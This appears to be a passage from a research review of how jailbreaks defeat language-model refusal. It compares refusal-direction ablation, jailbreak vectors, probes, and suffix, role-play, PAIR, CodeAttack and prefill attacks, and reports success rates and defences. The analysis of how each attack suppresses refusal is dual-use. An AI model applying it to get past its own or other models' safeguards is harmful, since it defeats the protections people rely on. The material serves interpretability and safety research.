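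The vectors were also similar to one another, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66 in the four models with the most working jailbreaks. A vector from requests translated into Italian, which rarely worked as a jailbreak, was less similar to them, and a vector for happiness was less similar still. Neither comparison vector came from a long set of instructions that fails to jailbreak the model, so the similarity could partly reflect features that long or heavily formatted prompts share.

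To find out what the shared part contains, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery computed a harmfulness vector from matched harmful and harmless questions and removed its direction from each jailbreak vector. The third column of the table shows the effect. On Llama-2 13B, 58% of jailbreaks still worked after subtracting the modified vectors, compared with none after subtracting the original ones. On MPT 7B almost nothing changed, which makes sense because that model's jailbreak vectors were only weakly related to the harmfulness vector.

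The paper concludes that different jailbreaks share a mechanism and that suppressing harmfulness is a central part of it, though not the only one. Even after the harmfulness component is removed, the vectors restore refusal more often than a random vector does. However, the researchers acknowledge that a single harmfulness vector may not capture everything the model represents about harm, so some of the remaining effect could come from harmfulness they didn't remove.

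Subtracting these vectors also damages the models. It restored refusal most completely in Qwen, but Qwen's MMLU accuracy fell by 16 percentage points, compared with up to 5 points for the Llama models and 2.8 for Vicuna and MPT. The effect depends on the layer. When the researchers subtracted Qwen's vectors at layer 4 instead of layer 20, between 63% and 74% of jailbreaks still worked, close to the 77% that still worked with a random vector at that layer.

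### Probes that fail on unfamiliar attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the resulting prompts on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters each. (They report 10,800 prompts in total, although 35 × 300 is 10,500.) They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from a model's activations at the last token of the prompt whether a jailbreak would succeed. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks that can detect nonlinear patterns.

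When the training and test prompts came from the same attack methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. Guessing would give 50%, because Kirch and colleagues balanced successes and failures. They then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks at a time and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Only Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning, had consistently better results.

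Kirch and colleagues infer that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. Pushing activations in the direction that a neural-network probe associated with jailbreak success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers to requests without a jailbreak, so the probes had found features with some causal influence.

Even so, poor transfer is weaker evidence against a shared mechanism than it may seem, because a probe can use anything that helps it predict success in its training data, including the style of the attack. Suppose role-play prompts succeed 80% of the time and translated prompts 10%. A probe that only detects role-play will predict success quite well, even if every success depends on a fall in the refusal component. The same probe will be useless on an attack it wasn't trained on, and it may do worse than guessing if the new attack looks like one that usually failed.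 Kirch and colleagues say there might be universal features that their probes can't detect.

The two studies also make different comparisons. A jailbreak vector captures the difference between a prompt with and without the jailbreak, while a probe distinguishes successful jailbreaks from failed ones. Nearly all jailbreaks could lower the refusal component even if that drop poorly predicts which of them succeed.

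### Why restored refusal is ambiguous

Restoration experiments and jailbreak vectors face the same objection. Arditi and colleagues showed that adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless instructions, such as requests to discuss yoga. A large enough push towards refusal can therefore probably stop a jailbreak regardless of how it works, so stopping one this way doesn't reveal its mechanism.

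This objection applies more to some types of restoration than to others. Suppose a simplified model refuses whenever its refusal component is larger than a separate push to comply. For a plain harmful request, the refusal component is 5 and the push to comply is 1, so the model refuses. Three hypothetical attacks each make it comply in a different way.

| Attack | Refusal component | Push to comply | Add 5 to refusal | Reset refusal to 5 |
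|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppresses refusal | 0.5 | 1 | refuses | refuses |
| Does some of each | 3 | 4 | refuses | refuses |
| Only adds a push to comply | 5 | 6 | refuses | complies |

Adding a fixed amount of refusal blocks all three attacks, including the one that left the refusal component unchanged, so blocking an attack this way doesn't show that the attack reduced refusal. Subtracting a jailbreak vector has the same problem, because in most models these vectors point partly against harmfulness, and subtracting one makes any prompt look more harmful to the model. The researchers found that adding their harmfulness vector caused refusals of harmless questions.

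Resetting the component, as Yu and colleagues did, is more informative. If an attack leaves the component at its normal level, a reset changes nothing and the attack should still work. So if a reset restores refusal, that is evidence that the drop in the component contributed to the attack's success. The drop may not have been enough on its own, because a reset also blocks the mixed attack, which works partly because of the extra push to comply. A reset also can't distinguish an attack that lowers the component directly from one that disguises the harm in the request, because it would block both.

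Yu and colleagues' method is also imperfect because they used one average for all requests, so any request whose normal refusal component is below that average gets back more than it lost. One way to check the effect is to apply the same treatment to harmless requests and count the refusals, as researchers have done for restoration under prefill attacks.

The closest check in their paper is a comparison of general ability. With the refusal component fixed, Llama-3 8B's score on MT-Bench, a test in which another model grades written answers out of ten, fell from 7.24 to 7.07. If fixing the component at the level of harmful requests had made the model refuse most questions, the score should have fallen much further. The small drop would be good evidence against the objection, but the table labels these rows with the abbreviation for ablation, while the caption and text describe restoration.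 If the scores come from ablated models, they don't show whether restoration makes the model refuse harmless requests.

### Two tests that would separate the explanations

A better approach is to leave the jailbreak prompt out and transfer its effects to a plain harmful request. Let d = h(A(x)) − h(x) be the change that an attack causes in the activation at some token, for instance one of the template tokens, which are the same in both prompts. This change splits into a part along the refusal direction and a part perpendicular to it:

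d₁ = (u · d) u

d₂ = d − d₁

In the first test, researchers add only d₁ to the plain request, which lowers the refusal component exactly as far as the attack did. If the model complies, that drop is enough to explain the jailbreak. In the second test, they add only d₂. If the model complies, the attack can work without lowering the refusal component. The tests give a different pattern of results for each of the imaginary attacks.

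| Attack | Only the refusal part, d₁ | Only the rest, d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Suppresses refusal | complies | refuses |
| Does some of each | refuses | refuses |
| Only adds a push to comply | refuses | complies |

At a single token and layer, the second test produces the same vector as restoration. Adding d₂ to the plain activation gives h(x) + d₂, which is the attacked activation with its refusal component reset to its value without the attack. The two experiments differ in the surrounding text, because during restoration the model can still attend to the jailbreak prompt. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that most attacks would fail the second test. The first test would provide more new information, since restoration can't distinguish an attack that only suppresses refusal from one that also needs to change the activation in another direction.

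Ablation is an extreme form of the first test. It also changes the activations for a plain harmful request only along the refusal direction, but the researcher chooses how far the component falls rather than matching the drop an attack causes. When Yu and colleagues reset the component to its average for harmless requests, the original Llama-3 8B gave harmful answers 53.3% of the time, Mistral 7B 85.6% and Gemma 7B 92.8%. If a jailbreak prompt lowered the component just as far, that drop could explain many of its successes, particularly on Gemma. If the prompt lowered it only halfway, we couldn't tell from these figures whether that was enough.

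*Understanding Jailbreak Success* includes two experiments that come close to the proposed tests. In one, the researchers added complete jailbreak vectors to 70 plain harmful requests. Depending on the jailbreak type, 34% to 83% of answers were harmful on Vicuna 13B and 27% to 93% on Qwen, compared with 3% and 0% for a random vector. The average change from a jailbreak can therefore cause compliance without the jailbreak's text. But each vector contained both d₁ and d₂, so either part could have caused the result.

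The other is the experiment that removes the harmfulness direction from the vector and subtracts the remainder from jailbroken prompts. The harmfulness direction differs slightly from the usual refusal direction because it comes from the last token of the instruction rather than from the template. On most of the models, removing it made restoration much less effective, which suggests that this part of the change accounts for much of the effect. The experiment doesn't show whether the remainder can cause a jailbreak, because that would require adding it to a plain request.

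### Restoring the states of individual requests

Two papers from 2026 restore refusal more selectively. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) paired each harmful request with a harmless one with the same topic and form, and put both into the same role-play script. They then measured the difference between the harmful and harmless requests, with and without the script, at the template tokens that open the model's answer.

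Chowdhury and colleagues compute their repair vector by taking the difference between harmful and harmless requests without the script, then subtracting the same difference with the script. Any effect the script has equally on both kinds of request, such as lengthening the prompt or setting a tone, cancels out, which removes a confound that remains in ordinary jailbreak vectors. To look for the layers where repair works, they added the vector to harmful role-play prompts. They treat this step as exploratory because they built and tested the vector on the same requests.

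In later experiments, the researchers divided the jailbreak scripts into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested their interventions on new requests. One intervention replaces the activations at the opening tokens with those from a run of the same request with one part of the script removed. For a harmless request, the replacement activations also come from a harmless run, so they are not inherently biased towards refusal. The researchers also checked whether answers to harmless requests were still useful under the interventions.

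The experiment restored refusal by reversing selected activation changes that the role-play had caused. This answers part of the objection, because the restored activations come from the request itself and not from an average of harmful requests. But the replacement covers the entire activation at those tokens, so the result can't show whether the refusal direction alone restored refusal.

In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) looked for the smallest set of changes that would restore refusal for each prompt. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into contributions from a large set of directions, many of which people can interpret. Their method finds the token and direction where resetting the value to what it was for the original request should do most to restore the first word of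 the model's original response. It makes that change, recalculates and repeats up to 20 times.

On Llama-3.1 8B, about six to eight resets in the early layers were usually enough to restore refusal. Gemma-3 27B needed about nine in its intermediate layers. Two earlier methods that the researchers adapted for comparison usually failed even after 20 changes. In Llama's early layers, most of the resets were on tokens of the user's prompt. In the middle layers, more of them were on template tokens and punctuation.

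Resetting two directions in a middle layer restored refusal for one AutoDAN prompt on Llama. The first reset strengthened a direction that is active on harmful requests, and the second weakened a direction that is most active on harmless requests for computer code. The prompt may have activated the code direction by telling the model to operate in a "Developer Mode". This looks like the mixed attack in the imaginary example, which suppresses a sign of harm and also makes the request seem ordinary.

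Kumar and Ahuja count a refusal as restored when the answer begins with the same word as the original refusal, but they document cases where this measure fails. Their interpretations are also uncertain. When they repaired the same AutoDAN prompt in an early layer, the last of five resets strengthened a direction associated with harmless questions, yet the model then refused. They suspect they misread what that direction represents.

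## Whether the model still recognises the request as harmful

Researchers can't tell from a restored refusal whether the jailbreak had kept the model from recognising the harm or had only suppressed the refusal. They need to measure recognition and refusal separately. The usual refusal direction, which is computed by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, may represent recognition of harm, the decision to refuse, or some of both.

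Whether an ablated model still recognises a request as harmful depends on what the refusal direction represents. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* notes that earlier work often took the direction to represent harmfulness and described ablation as making a model represent the request as harmless. If that is right, ablation resembles a jailbreak that disguises the request. If the direction mainly represents the decision to refuse, an ablated model should still recognise the harm, and ablation resembles only the jailbreaks that leave this recognition intact.

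### An early disagreement about suffixes

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou and colleagues extracted directions from Vicuna 13B that distinguish harmful from harmless instructions. These directions classified over 90% of new instructions correctly, even when the researchers added hand-written jailbreaks or adversarial suffixes. They concluded that something other than a failure to recognise harm must explain why the model complied.

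Arditi and colleagues later found that adding a suffix to harmful requests suppressed the refusal direction almost to its level on harmless requests. In an online discussion in 2024, Arditi argued that the two studies had measured different things. The directions from the 2023 study kept working on prompts that the model no longer refused, so Arditi reasoned that they must track whether an instruction is harmful rather than whether the model will refuse it.

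According to Arditi et al., the refusal direction is strongly active on the words of the harmful request, with or without an adversarial suffix. The suffix suppresses it only at the template tokens that follow.

This suggests that the refusal direction partly encodes the model's recognition of harm, at least on the tokens of the request itself. It also limits what we can conclude from a surviving harm signal, because a signal on those tokens will survive any suffix, however effective.

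The 90% figure is also weak evidence of the signal's strength. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness reading most in this model, Vicuna 13B. Both results can be true. Suppose harmful requests score 10, harmless ones score 0, and the classifier's cutoff is 3. A jailbreak that lowers every harmful request's score to 4 removes more than half of the signal without causing any errors.

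### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Researchers can use a model's mistakes to separate harmfulness from refusal. Chat models sometimes answer harmful requests without any jailbreak, and sometimes refuse harmless ones that contain an alarming word, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill the lights in a room.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* used both kinds of mistake to study Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template. At each position they computed two averages, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored each mistake by

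s = cos(h, c₁) − cos(h, c₂)

where h is the activation, c₁ is the average for refused harmful requests and c₂ the average for answered harmless ones. A positive score means that the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests.

At the last instruction token, the scores tracked whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model had answered were mostly closer to c₁, and harmless requests that it had refused were mostly closer to c₂. At the last template token, the pattern reversed, and the scores tracked whether the model had refused. This fits the drop in refusals when the researchers left out the template tokens after the request. Llama-3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%, and the other two models' rates fell by about 15 and 17 percentage points.

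The researchers therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token, each as a difference in mean activations. On Llama-2, the two had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1, but adding either one to the activations for harmless instructions could make a model refuse. At the best layers of Llama-3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time and the refusal direction 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models. Because both directions could cause refusals, refusal rates alone couldn't show what either one represents.

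After each instruction, the researchers added a question asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No", so perceiving harm would lead it to agree. If steering changes the model's judgement of harm, its answer should flip.

| Instruction | Steering | Answer if the judgement flips | What Qwen2 7B tended to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Towards harmfulness | Certainly | Certainly |
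| Harmless | Towards refusal | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Away from harmfulness | No | No |
| Harmful | Away from refusal | No | Certainly |

Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement from harmless to harmful and from harmful to harmless, while steering along the refusal direction generally did not change it. The researchers found similar results with other models and wordings.

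This is good causal evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the judgement of harm. The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker, because "No" is also a natural way to refuse and "Certainly" a natural way to agree. If the refusal direction slightly raised perceived harm but pushed the model much harder towards saying "No", the table would look the same. The test shows only that any effect on judgement is smaller than the effect on wording.

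A single harmfulness direction may also be too coarse. When the researchers extracted separate directions for different categories of harm in Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the equivalent refusal directions. An attack could therefore hide the harm specific to one category while barely changing the measurement along the general harmfulness direction.

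### How a model turns recognition into refusal

Evidence that doesn't rely on a refusal direction also supports the distinction. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of 18 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. It examined what each layer's attention and MLP add to the residual stream.

For recognition, they trained linear classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests using each part's output. For refusal, they converted the residual stream into scores for possible next words and computed

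RES(h) = log Σ exp(z_r) − log Σ exp(z_c)

where the first sum covers words that tend to open a refusal, the second covers words that tend to open a compliant answer, and z is a word's score. The change in RES when a part adds its output is the amount of refusal that it writes.

Harmfulness was easier to read from attention outputs, particularly in early layers, and it was already readable in the base models. Chat training did not systematically make it easier to read, but in all 18 pairs it increased how much more refusal the MLPs write for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The final quarter of the layers' median share of the positive writing rose from 23% before training to 64% after it.

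The measure may favour late layers, since a model normally converts activations into word scores only after the last one. But that bias wouldn't explain why the writing increased with training. Weng and colleagues also changed attention outputs in earlier layers, which shifted the model's leaning towards refusal. Then resetting the later MLP outputs to their normal values removed much of the shift, which supports a causal path from attention to the later MLPs.

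On this account, the model can recognise harm and still fail to refuse if something interferes with the later step, which writes the refusal signal. Weng and colleagues found that some jailbreaks had weak signals at both stages, while others kept more of the recognition signal but weakened the refusal signal.

### Suffixes, templates and persuasion

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* measured its harmfulness and refusal readings on GCG suffixes, jailbreak templates and persuasion prompts. Suffixes and templates generally pushed the refusal reading below zero, but the harmfulness reading often stayed high. Some persuasion prompts pushed the harmfulness reading below zero, which means the model's activations resembled those for harmless requests.

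The researchers then classified a prompt as harmful if its average harmfulness reading across layers was positive. The table gives the percentage of successful jailbreak prompts that this test still classified as harmful.

| Model | Adversarial suffix | Persuasion | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

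Whether the model still recognises the request as harmful depends on both the model and the type of attack. Most successful suffixes left the request clearly recognisable as harmful. Depending on the model, between 25% and 58% of successful persuasion prompts made the request look harmless, and the rest worked even though the model still recognised it as harmful. Templates hid the harm from Qwen2 in nearly half of cases but never from the two Llama models.

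These figures depend on the cutoff. The researchers chose zero because it assigns each activation to the closer average, but they acknowledge that another value may be better. They also warn that the detector can fail on prompts unlike those used to build it, and that the results may not hold for models larger than 8 billion parameters.

Chowdhury and colleagues studied role-play with tighter controls, using the matched harmful and harmless requests described earlier. Let r be the average difference between the two kinds of request without the role-play script, and δ the same difference with it. They measured how much of the original difference remained as

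ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

A ρ near 1 means the difference is about as strong as before, and a ρ near 0 means little of it is left in that direction. For example, if the original difference has length 10 and the script leaves 3 units of it, ρ is 0.3.

In successful attacks, the difference stayed strong on the words of the request but weakened at the template tokens that open the answer. Where the comparison was possible, the difference at those tokens was weaker when the script had overturned a refusal than when the refusal held. The pattern appeared across three model families and four hand-written scripts, and automatically generated role-play produced a similar one.

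The harm signal on the request survived the role-play scripts, even though part of each script came before the request and could have changed the activations on it. A suffix cannot change those activations because it comes after the request. Role-play seems to weaken the signal between the request and the start of the answer, much as Arditi described for suffixes.

### Role-play, rewriting and code in HARC

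*HARC* took its directions from the same two token positions, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. It compared three attacks on Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On Llama, the directions overlapped most around layer 12 and separated in the late layers, so the main comparison uses layer 27.

With the "Do Anything Now" role-play prompts, Llama's refusal signal was low and its harmfulness signal remained active from about layer 12 to layer 28. This agrees with the results of Chowdhury and colleagues. Ablation should have a similar effect if the refusal direction mainly carries the decision to refuse.

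The rewriting attack PAIR, by contrast, pushed the harmfulness signal below the level of harmless prompts in nearly all of Llama's layers. The researchers suggest that the rewritten requests resemble educational or safety-conscious questions. But the refusal signal was active, so it is puzzling that the model complied. The signal may have been too weak to cause a refusal, or it may have had little influence on the answer at that depth. The comparison only measures projections, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, PAIR didn't remove the refusal component, whereas ablation does. In the earlier study of attention heads, PAIR also left Llama-2 7B's refusal head at almost exactly its normal level.

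CodeAttack, which disguises requests as programming tasks, left both the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal close to their levels on harmless prompts. Ablation also lowers the refusal signal, but with CodeAttack that signal may have been low because the model didn't recognise the request as harmful.

The three attacks were harder to tell apart on Qwen2.5. CodeAttack again looked harmless, but "Do Anything Now" and PAIR had moderate to high readings along both the harmfulness and refusal directions. The contrast between role-play that suppresses refusal and rewriting that suppresses harmfulness therefore comes from a single model.

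The researchers also measured both signals in the answers, using two further directions built from activations averaged over the first 32 answer tokens. The harmfulness direction contrasts harmful answers with harmless ones, and the refusal direction contrasts refusals with harmful answers. They obtained the harmful answers by ablating the original refusal direction. Both signals returned strongly with "Do Anything Now" and PAIR but more weakly with CodeAttack, whose refusal signal was negative in Llama's late layers.

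The paper's view that the refusal signal returns too late to change the answer is plausible, but the plot shows each category only at the token where its signal peaks. This shows that the signals appear at some point in the answer, but not whether they stay strong throughout. To test whether timing explains why the model still answers, researchers would need to produce the same signal earlier and check whether the model refuses.

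The paper's training experiment is indirect evidence that the attacks differ. The researchers trained Llama so that the harmfulness and refusal signals rise together on harmful requests. PAIR's success rate fell from 47.0% to 6.0%, while CodeAttack's fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. They attribute the smaller drop to CodeAttack leaving almost no signal for this training to strengthen.

However, ordinary refusal training on the same data had a similarly uneven effect. PAIR's success rate fell to 4.7%, and CodeAttack's rose to 45.5%. Linking the two directions therefore may not explain why PAIR stopped working. The results suggest that teaching a model to refuse plainly harmful requests gives little protection against a request whose harm it doesn't recognise.

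### What an ablated model still recognises

The remaining question is which of these attacks ablation resembles. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, provide the most direct evidence. They made Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B comply with harmful requests in three ways:

- applying the weight-edit form of ablation, often called abliteration, to selected parts of the model;
- fine-tuning the model on harmful requests paired with harmful answers;
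- using reinforcement learning to reward answers that break a safety policy.

The experiment shows whether a model can stop refusing and still recognise harm. It doesn't compare ablation with jailbreak prompts, because all three of these methods change the model's weights. They brought harmful compliance close to the maximum score on two sets of requests.

Kabir and Tiganj then asked each model to judge harmful requests instead of answering them. They asked how far a request breaks safety policy, how strongly an assistant should refuse it and how much practical help with harm it seeks. Each possible answer was labelled with a letter, and they measured the probability the model gave each letter. This avoids the main weakness of the "Certainly" or "No" test, because a push towards refusing or agreeing would not obviously favour one letter over another.

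The ablated Llama model rated requests as harmful and deserving of refusal nearly as the original did, but it complied when asked directly. Ablation weakened these judgements in Qwen, though less than harmful fine-tuning did. The reinforcement-learning models judged requests about as well as the originals, while the fine-tuned models in both families lost much of this ability.

For Llama, this is strong evidence against the idea that ablation works by making harmful requests look harmless. The Qwen result is harder to interpret. The estimated direction may have partly represented harmfulness, so removing it would also have removed some of the model's recognition of harm. The edit could also have changed how the model answers questions about safety without changing whether it recognises harm.

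In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, fine-tuning on up to 400 harmful examples barely changed the internal measure of harmfulness, whereas Kabir and Tiganj's fine-tuned models could no longer judge harm reliably when asked. The two studies used different training, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other, but a model's activations may still encode more about harm than its answers show.

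Kabir and Tiganj also tested whether the models could act on their remaining recognition of harm. They told the models to consider whether a request was unsafe before answering, and scored harmful compliance from 1 to 5. Compliance fell moderately in the ablated Qwen and more sharply in the ablated Llama. Safety instructions can therefore still influence a model after ablation, as the Llama-2 system prompt did in the 2024 study.

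However, a lower harmfulness score after this reminder isn't a reliable sign that the model recognises the request as harmful. The score fell from 5.0 to 2.7 for the reinforcement-learning Llama and from 4.9 to 2.5 for the fine-tuned Llama, even though the fine-tuned model had mostly lost its ability to judge harm. Fine-tuning had also reduced its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76.9% to 2.4%, so its lower harmfulness score may partly reflect poor answers.

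In a final test, Kabir and Tiganj restored each model's refusal component to the value that the original model had on the same prompt. This brought back refusals strongly in the ablated models, partly in the reinforcement-learning models and hardly at all in the fine-tuned ones. The ablation result is unsurprising because the repair puts back what the edit removed. The other results show that a model can comply with harmful requests because of changes that restoring one direction doesn't undo. They used only two models and didn't repeat the training with different random seeds, so the differences between methods could partly reflect the particular training runs.

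### How closely each attack resembles ablation

Ablation suppresses refusal while the model still recognises the request as harmful. Of the attacks studied, adversarial suffixes most consistently have the same effect. Role-play looks similar on Llama models. CodeAttack resembles ablation only in suppressing refusal, and PAIR is the least similar.

The comparison is approximate because the evidence about ablation comes from models' answers to questions, while the evidence about prompts comes from their activations. A stricter test would collect both kinds of evidence from one model, under each attack and after ablation. The table leaves out prefill attacks, which don't change the model's activations at the prompt tokens.

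| Attack type | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal at the end of the prompt | Likeness to ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, for reference | Judgements near normal on Llama-3.1 8B, weaker on Qwen2.5 7B | Removed | – |
| Adversarial suffix (GCG) | Still positive for 91% to 100% of successful prompts | Low | High |
| Role-play and other templates | Intact on Llama models; positive for 53.5% of successful prompts on Qwen2 7B | Low on Llama-3.1 8B; moderate to high on Qwen2.5 7B | High on Llama, uncertain on Qwen |
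| Persuasion | Still positive for 42% to 75% of successful prompts | Uncertain | Varies between prompts |
| Rewriting (PAIR) | Below harmless prompts on Llama-3.1 8B; moderate to high on Qwen2.5 7B | Active on Llama-3.1 8B; moderate to high on Qwen2.5 7B | Low |
| Code framing (CodeAttack) | Close to harmless prompts | Close to harmless prompts | Partial: refusal is low, but so is recognition |

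## Attacks that write the start of the model's answer

A prefill attack fixes the first words of the model's answer but leaves intact the refusal component in the model's activations over the prompt. Ablation removes that component, so the two attacks work differently, at least over the prompt.

The intact refusal component has little effect because the attack throws away the word it would have produced. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) puts this in terms of probabilities. Normally the model draws the first token of its answer from P(· | x), where x is the prompt. If the attacker fixes the first k tokens, ŷ(1) to ŷ(k), the model's own writing starts with

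y(k+1) ~ P(· | x, ŷ(1), …, ŷ(k))

The model may still give a refusal word a 95% chance of coming first, but that prediction isn't used because the attacker has already written the start of the answer. The model instead predicts the next word of an answer that begins with an agreement to help. It can still attend to the prompt as it does this, so it is less obvious why it doesn't return to refusing a few words later.

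### Why the first few tokens matter so much

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They forced base models to begin their answers with an apology and a statement that they could not help. On 330 harmful requests, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma 7B. Since base models can already continue a refusal, safety training only has to make them start one.

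Developers' training seems to have taken this shortcut. Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base versions of each model, token by token, on a set of harmful answers. The predictions of the two versions differed far more over the first few tokens than later on. The probability of a harmful answer h is a product:

P(h | x) = P(first token | x) × P(rest | x, first token)

Training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero just by making the model unlikely to start one, even if the probability of continuing after a harmful start stays near 1. A prefill supplies the first token, so only the probability of continuing matters. Ordinary training does little to lower that probability. People rarely write example answers that start to help and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful openings that reinforcement learning would penalise.

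Qi and colleagues started Llama-2 7B Chat's answers with the first few tokens of a harmful answer. The model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given five tokens and 57.0% when given forty. They then trained it on answers that begin harmfully and switch to a refusal, which cut these rates to 2.8% and 4.5%.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why safety training mainly changes the start of the answer. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts much of the rest, so there is little left to learn. The training signal on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so the signal is 95 times larger for an opening word at 5% than for a later word at 99%. Their proof assumes that later probabilities are close to 1. In the Llama models they measured, exact-word probabilities were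 nearer 0.5, so the effect is probably weaker in practice than in the proof.

They also found that protecting the start of the answer isn't enough. They placed a short harmful passage at a random point inside a refusal, so the answer opened safely, and let the model continue. The table gives attack success rates with 25-token harmful passages for Llama-2 7B Chat after three kinds of extra training.

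| Extra training | Passage at the start (prefill) | Passage inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| Recovering from a harmful opening | 3.8 | 18.4 |
| Recovering from a harmful passage at any point | 6.5 | 2.7 |

Plain refusal training left the model highly vulnerable to prefill attacks, so recovery training doesn't help merely by showing the model more refusals. The last column suggests that the model tends to continue whatever it has most recently written, at any point in the answer.

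Other training methods also affect more than the opening words of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that suppressed unsafe words 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100 and also improved resistance to prefill. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the request and commit to a decision before it replies, which moves the effect of training from the opening words to the assessment. Overwriting the decision still changed how safe the reply was, so an attacker who can write the start of an answer might be able to write the decision too.

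Adversarial suffixes may exploit the same weakness. GCG usually searches for a suffix that makes an agreeing opening more likely, and in tests by Qi and colleagues, recovery training lowered its success rate from 36.5% to 18.4%. They compared the retrained model with the original, so some of that drop could come from extra refusal training in general. Even if both attacks depend on the first few words of the answer, only the suffix influences those words by changing activations in the prompt.

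### What the model represents during a prefill attack

Kwon studied the model's activations during the attack, mainly in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Forcing the answer to begin with three words of agreement reduced refusals from 100 to 3 on a set of 100 harmful requests. Kwon trained a linear probe to detect harmful requests from the activation at the last token of the prompt. The probe's average score was 0.975 for the 97 requests that the model answered under attack, compared with 0.966 for harmful requests that it refused without the attack and 0.055 for harmless ones. Three other models with 1.7 to 3.8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

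The match between 0.975 and 0.966 is expected, because the two groups consist of nearly the same requests and a prefill can't change the activations that the probe reads. The scores do show that the model represented these requests as harmful before the prefill.

With a weaker opening, which acknowledged the request without agreeing to it, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. In a random pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. The signal over the prompt therefore seems to influence the answer when the opening is weaker. Ablation would leave no refusal component at the prompt to have this influence.

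Whether the probe measures harm or refusal is debatable. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that activations at the end of the template track refusal more than harm. But the probe gave an average score of only 0.225 to harmless requests that contained alarming words, even though Kwon's model refused 59% of them, which suggests that it measures harm. Unfamiliar phrasing may explain part of that low score, because the probe also gave unsafe requests from the same collection an average of just 0.49. The question matters little for the comparison with ablation, since a prefill changes neither signal at the end of the template.

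### Restoring refusal during the answer

Kwon next tried to restore refusal by adding the harm direction to the activations at the answer's tokens, including the forced ones. In one middle layer, this restored refusal on 48% of harmful requests. Random vectors of the same length, at right angles to the harm direction, restored it on 14% on average, though individual vectors ranged from 0% to 60%. With a harm direction computed from separate requests, the figures were 42% for the harm direction and 13% on average for the random vectors.

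The same treatment made the model refuse 12% of harmless requests, so it did more than push every answer towards refusal. The results depended heavily on where Kwon added the vector. Adding it to the prompt as well restored refusal on 58% of harmful requests but also made the model refuse 40% of harmless ones.

To find out which part of the answer matters, Kwon restricted the change to parts of a window made up of the forced opening and the next 18 tokens.

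| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Whole window | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Onset of the answer only | 9% |

The "second half" still lies within the first couple of sentences, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can recover deep into a long answer. The forced words were essential, since changing only the tokens that the model had written restored refusal in at most 3% of cases. Recovery also depended on the wording of the opening. Refusal came back in 86% of cases after a one-word opening, but in at most 12% after a longer one that promised detailed instructions.

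In a stronger intervention, Kwon averaged the model's activations early in the answer when it was refusing normally, subtracted the average under attack, and added the difference during new attacks. This restored refusal on 74% of requests not used to compute the difference, while a random vector of equal length restored none. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. The same procedure restored refusal on 69% of requests in Phi-3-mini, a model from another family.

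This difference covers the whole activation, so the result can't show how much of the effect comes from the refusal direction. The difference was also taken from answers in which the model was already writing a refusal, so the vector may partly encode that a refusal is under way. In that case, adding it would be like changing the text the model is continuing.

In a further experiment, Kwon replaced the entire activation at the start of the answer with the average activation for harmful requests, and refusal returned to between 97% and 100%. Using the average for harmless requests restored refusal just as well, so the first result doesn't show that the missing harm signal had caused the compliance. Overwriting the activation probably erases the trace of the agreeing words, and the model then treats the request as it would have without them.

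### Continuing the text or suppressing refusal

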